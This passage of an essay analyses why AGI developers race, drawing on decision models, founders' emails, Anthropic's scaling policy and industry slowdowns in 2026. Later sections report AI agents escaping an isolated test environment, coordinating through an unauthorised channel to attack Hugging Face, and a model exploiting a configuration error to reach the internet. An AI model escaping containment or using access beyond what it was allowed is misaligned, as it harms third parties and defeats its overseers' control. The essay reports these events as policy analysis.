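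| She measures from | Second place | Racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25.7 | 6.3 | Second place |
| Leadership, at 100 | −82.6 | −81.5 | Race |

If she measures from zero, she settles for second place, which is also better on average. If she measures from the leader's position, second place is a certain loss of 60. Racing could leave her 130 short, but only racing could leave her with no loss, so she races even though it is worse on average. This works like the break-even effect, except that she never held the lead she counts as lost.

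With the odds at face value, she only narrowly prefers to race, and would give up the race if second place were worth 41 instead of 40. Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights raise the score for racing to −74.0, and she would then race unless second place were worth about 47 or more. So a loss frame could lead her to turn down a second place worth a third more than the race. In this example, failure harms only her. If racing made a catastrophe more likely, most of the harm would fall on other people and would not enter her scores.

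### Two other reasons to race

First place may really be worth far more than second. A company with AGI could use it to speed up its own research, and a lead of a few months might then become permanent. A founder who expects this has a good reason to race regardless of her reference point.

Remarks about the cost of falling behind often fit this explanation. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that superintelligence arrives early, and that Meta would waste $200 billion if it prepared for an early arrival that didn't happen. Preparing is still worthwhile if being late would cost Meta more than $600 billion. A company worth well over a trillion dollars could plausibly lose that much,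 so Zuckerberg may simply have compared two costs.

A founder may also race because she thinks her rival would build AGI less carefully or use it to take power. She would then want to win even if winning earned her no extra money. Her belief could be right, but it is flattering, and if two rivals each think the other is more reckless, at least one of them is wrong.

A founder who competes for the prize should have less reason to do so if the rival agrees to share the profits. One who competes out of fear of the rival should respond instead to proof that the rival is careful. OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a promise that suits the second kind of founder. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival met that description.

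A loss frame is harder to isolate, because sharing the profits would also make second place less of a loss. The best sign of one would be a founder who turned down second place even though she considered it better on average, after accounting for the prize and the rival's carelessness.

### How a race can start without any bias

Two developers may race towards a disaster both want to avoid, even if they judge the odds correctly and have no loss frame. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models the AGI race as a contest in which each side decides when to act. Investment theory usually predicts that people will delay a large, uncertain project because they can learn more by waiting. Tan argues that developers might not wait because a catastrophe would hit both sides, whoever caused it. The risk of catastrophe therefore counts equally against going first and going second, so it does not affect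 the choice between them.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, D the damage it would do to each side, L the value of being first and F the value of being second. If somebody is certain to build AGI, the two positions are worth:

First: (1 − p)L − pD

Second: (1 − p)F − pD

The difference is (1 − p)(L − F), which does not contain D. Being first is better whenever L is larger than F, however terrible the catastrophe would be. The table uses 100 for first place, 40 for second and 1,000 for the damage:

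| Outcome for one company | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| It builds AGI first | 45 | −120 |
| Its rival builds AGI first | −12 | −168 |
| Nobody builds AGI | 0 | 0 |

Without rivals, the company would build AGI only if the risk were below 9.1 per cent, so it would go ahead at 5 per cent but not at 20 per cent. If it is certain that a rival will go ahead, it will accept any risk short of 100 per cent. At 20 per cent, it would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it would still rather be first than second. Competition alone removes the threshold, since the company's reference point and its estimate of the danger stay the same.

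The result depends on what each side expects the other to do. At 20 per cent, a company that trusted its rival to wait would wait too, because 0 is better than −120. An agreement that both sides could verify might therefore be enough to stop the race. At 5 per cent, the agreement would be harder to keep, because each side would gain by breaking it.

The result also assumes that entering the race doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose the rival alone would create a 20 per cent risk, and the company could win by racing but would increase the risk for everyone. It should then race only if the total risk stays below 24.4 per cent. The argument that others would build AGI anyway therefore also depends on one more competitor adding little danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges part of the problem when he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the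 field".

In this calculation, a company that believes its rival is more dangerous can have a reason to race even if coming first brings no larger prize. Suppose first and second place are both worth 40, but the company believes the risk is 20 per cent if it wins and 25 per cent if the rival does. Winning is then worth −168 and losing −220, so the company still races. If the rival believes the opposite, it races too, and each side thinks it is reducing the risk.

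### Emails about Google and DeepMind

Private messages are better evidence of a founder's motives than speeches, though people may have their own reasons for releasing particular messages. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages among OpenAI's founders that came out in Musk's lawsuit and in blog posts OpenAI published in its own defence.

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He relied on the simplified model's first assumption, that somebody was certain to build AGI. He did not say he would count Google's success as a personal loss.

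Musk's language was more emotional. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024). He said it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His distress does not show that he already felt he was losing, although one would expect it from someone who did. The reason he gave was the danger of DeepMind's plans, and a person who believed in that danger would be distressed whatever his reference point.

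DeepMind seems to have treated OpenAI as a threat too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman's warning that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill the new organisation. It also reports that the terms of a proposed partnership with Microsoft in 2016 made Musk feel nauseous, and that he thought it was worth far more than $50 million for OpenAI not to look like Microsoft's marketing tool. A founder who cared only about beating DeepMind would have been less willing to pay for independence.

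The next dispute was about Musk himself, who wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive. In 2017 two co-founders warned him that the planned structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. He had feared that DeepMind would rule the world, and now his colleagues had a similar fear about him. He presumably considered himself a safer choice than DeepMind's leaders, and a belief that rivals are dangerous can easily favour the person who holds it.

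By 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was bound to fall behind Google unless it changed course. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote in an email quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, so he was asking for many times that total every year. He may have made this demand because he saw second place as worthless. But someone in a loss frame should keep gambling on a small chance of winning, and Musk was prepared to give up on OpenAI if the money did not come. According to OpenAI, he had also tried to make it part of Tesla, so he may have had another way to pursue AI.

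The emails are better evidence of a fear of what Google would do with AGI than of a loss frame. Nobody in them estimates what second place would be worth or agrees to a gamble he thinks is bad.

### Musk signs a pause letter and starts a company

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Musk signed it. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks earlier and announced it that July.

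A pause would have hurt xAI very little, since it had no model near the limit and could have used the six months to catch up. We can therefore infer almost nothing from Musk's signature about whether he would accept a competitive loss for safety. The signature doesn't prove he was insincere either. At a 20 per cent risk, the company in the table prefers a world in which nobody builds AGI, but it races if it expects others to go ahead. Someone in that position could honestly ask for a pause and start a company in case nobody agreed.

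In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A developer can therefore refuse to slow down because he sees no use for the time, even if he does not fear being overtaken.

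### Anthropic ties its pauses to its lead

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a policy of not training or deploying models unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It then changed the policy. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes some of its commitments depend on its rivals:

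| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
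| A competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A highly capable model here means, roughly, one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. Anthropic's first promise to delay applies only if no competitor is close behind, and its second applies only if every close competitor has been careful, so a single careless competitor close behind would release Anthropic from both.

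Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that if one company stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

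Another reason, unrelated to rivals, was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, such a declaration could trigger expensive protections or a pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, took significant responsibility for the change. He pointed out that earlier versions had already let Anthropic drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepted that the company was to blame for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

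Anthropic's promise to pause only while pausing would not lose it the lead looks like the policy of a company that measures outcomes from first place. But the simplified model predicts the same policy from a company that doesn't see falling behind as a loss, because stopping makes nobody safer if it only hands first place to someone equally dangerous or worse.

The promise to match careful competitors is more informative, because under it Anthropic would delay even if another company overtook it. A company that feared careless rivals could easily make that promise, but one that saw second place itself as the loss would not want to. As written, then, the policy fits a belief about rivals better than a loss frame. Nobody can yet tell whether Anthropic would keep the promise, because it requires strong evidence about every close competitor, and Anthropic would judge that evidence. Anthropic's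 *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### The slowdowns of September 2026

Tan argues that a disaster short of extinction would not stop the race, because the winner's prize would remain. Events in 2026 were a mild test of this prediction. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack, according to figures from the evaluation group METR cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

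That September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and gave this incident as one of his two reasons. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thought a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies let in independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

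Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Agreeing to a coordinated slowdown does little to rule out a loss frame. Amodei promised that the leading companies would not lose their commercial advantage, nor the United States its lead. If everyone slows down equally, nobody falls behind, so a founder whose baseline is first place could agree as readily as one who fears a catastrophe. Amodei also cited new evidence of the danger as his reason, which suggests that his beliefs changed.

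OpenAI's pause is better evidence, because the company stopped without waiting for its competitors. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

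In September, OpenAI also dropped plans to release the successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, after the new model did worse in safety tests, according to Exame, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Shelving a finished model is probably a bigger loss than 11 days of training. These decisions are evidence against the idea that OpenAI's leaders will accept any risk to avoid falling behind rivals. But a company whose models attack other organisations also faces lawsuits, regulation and angry customers, so stopping may have been the best way to protect its position.

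Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's leader Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Trump's phrase implies that nearly all the value goes to whoever is first. If he is right, racing can be explained without a loss frame, but if he is wrong, he may be treating a comfortable second place as a defeat.

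### A common limit for all developers

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a capability level that none would cross until they could monitor their models better. He suggested measuring it partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On the logarithmic version of this measure, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

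A limit like this would address the part of the race that depends on mistrust. In the simplified model at 20 per cent risk, each company waits if it can see that the others are waiting. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's scores would help its competitors, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for accepting "a real cost to itself".

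But companies would find the limit hard to check. Models from different companies divide words into different numbers of pieces. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) objects that Anthropic's models use many more pieces per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Developers also test their models on different data, and they can make a model more capable after its initial training without changing this score. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measures for this reason. His proposal did not come with an agreement between companies.

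### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports his view that six weeks is substantial in such a close race. He thinks the leading American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

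On those figures, the delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between a tenth and a quarter of the lead over China. The February policy did not clearly require the delay, because Anthropic had close competitors, so this is some evidence that Amodei considers some lost weeks acceptable.

The six-week delay looks smaller when compared with how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR had just estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if it stopped completely for six weeks, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at its earlier pace. Anthropic did not stop completely, but a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that it was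 also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which could slow it for longer than the delay itself.

Sceptics doubt that the delay was a sacrifice. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before going public. It released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

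The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy them that day, so nobody can tell how much the essay contributed, but investors did not treat the delay as a serious defeat. If a pause also attracts customers, employees and investors, a founder could pause in order to win.

Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, but voluntarily giving up that much of a lead would be hard to explain if he wanted to avoid falling behind more than almost anything else.

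Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic will accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too. Because the danger from a given model is the same under both rules, the gap is a rough measure of how much competition affects Anthropic's choices. It cannot show whether Amodei fears coming second or has calculated that a longer wait by one company would achieve little.

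Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to race, although by Amodei's account it could also promote safety from second place. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer and country joined it.

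If Amodei were continuing only because he feared being overtaken, he should say yes, because nobody could overtake him during such a pause. Mowshowitz expects him to say no. That would mean Amodei is continuing partly for the benefits he expects from AI, as in Bostrom's calculation, and that removing every rival would not be enough to make him stop.
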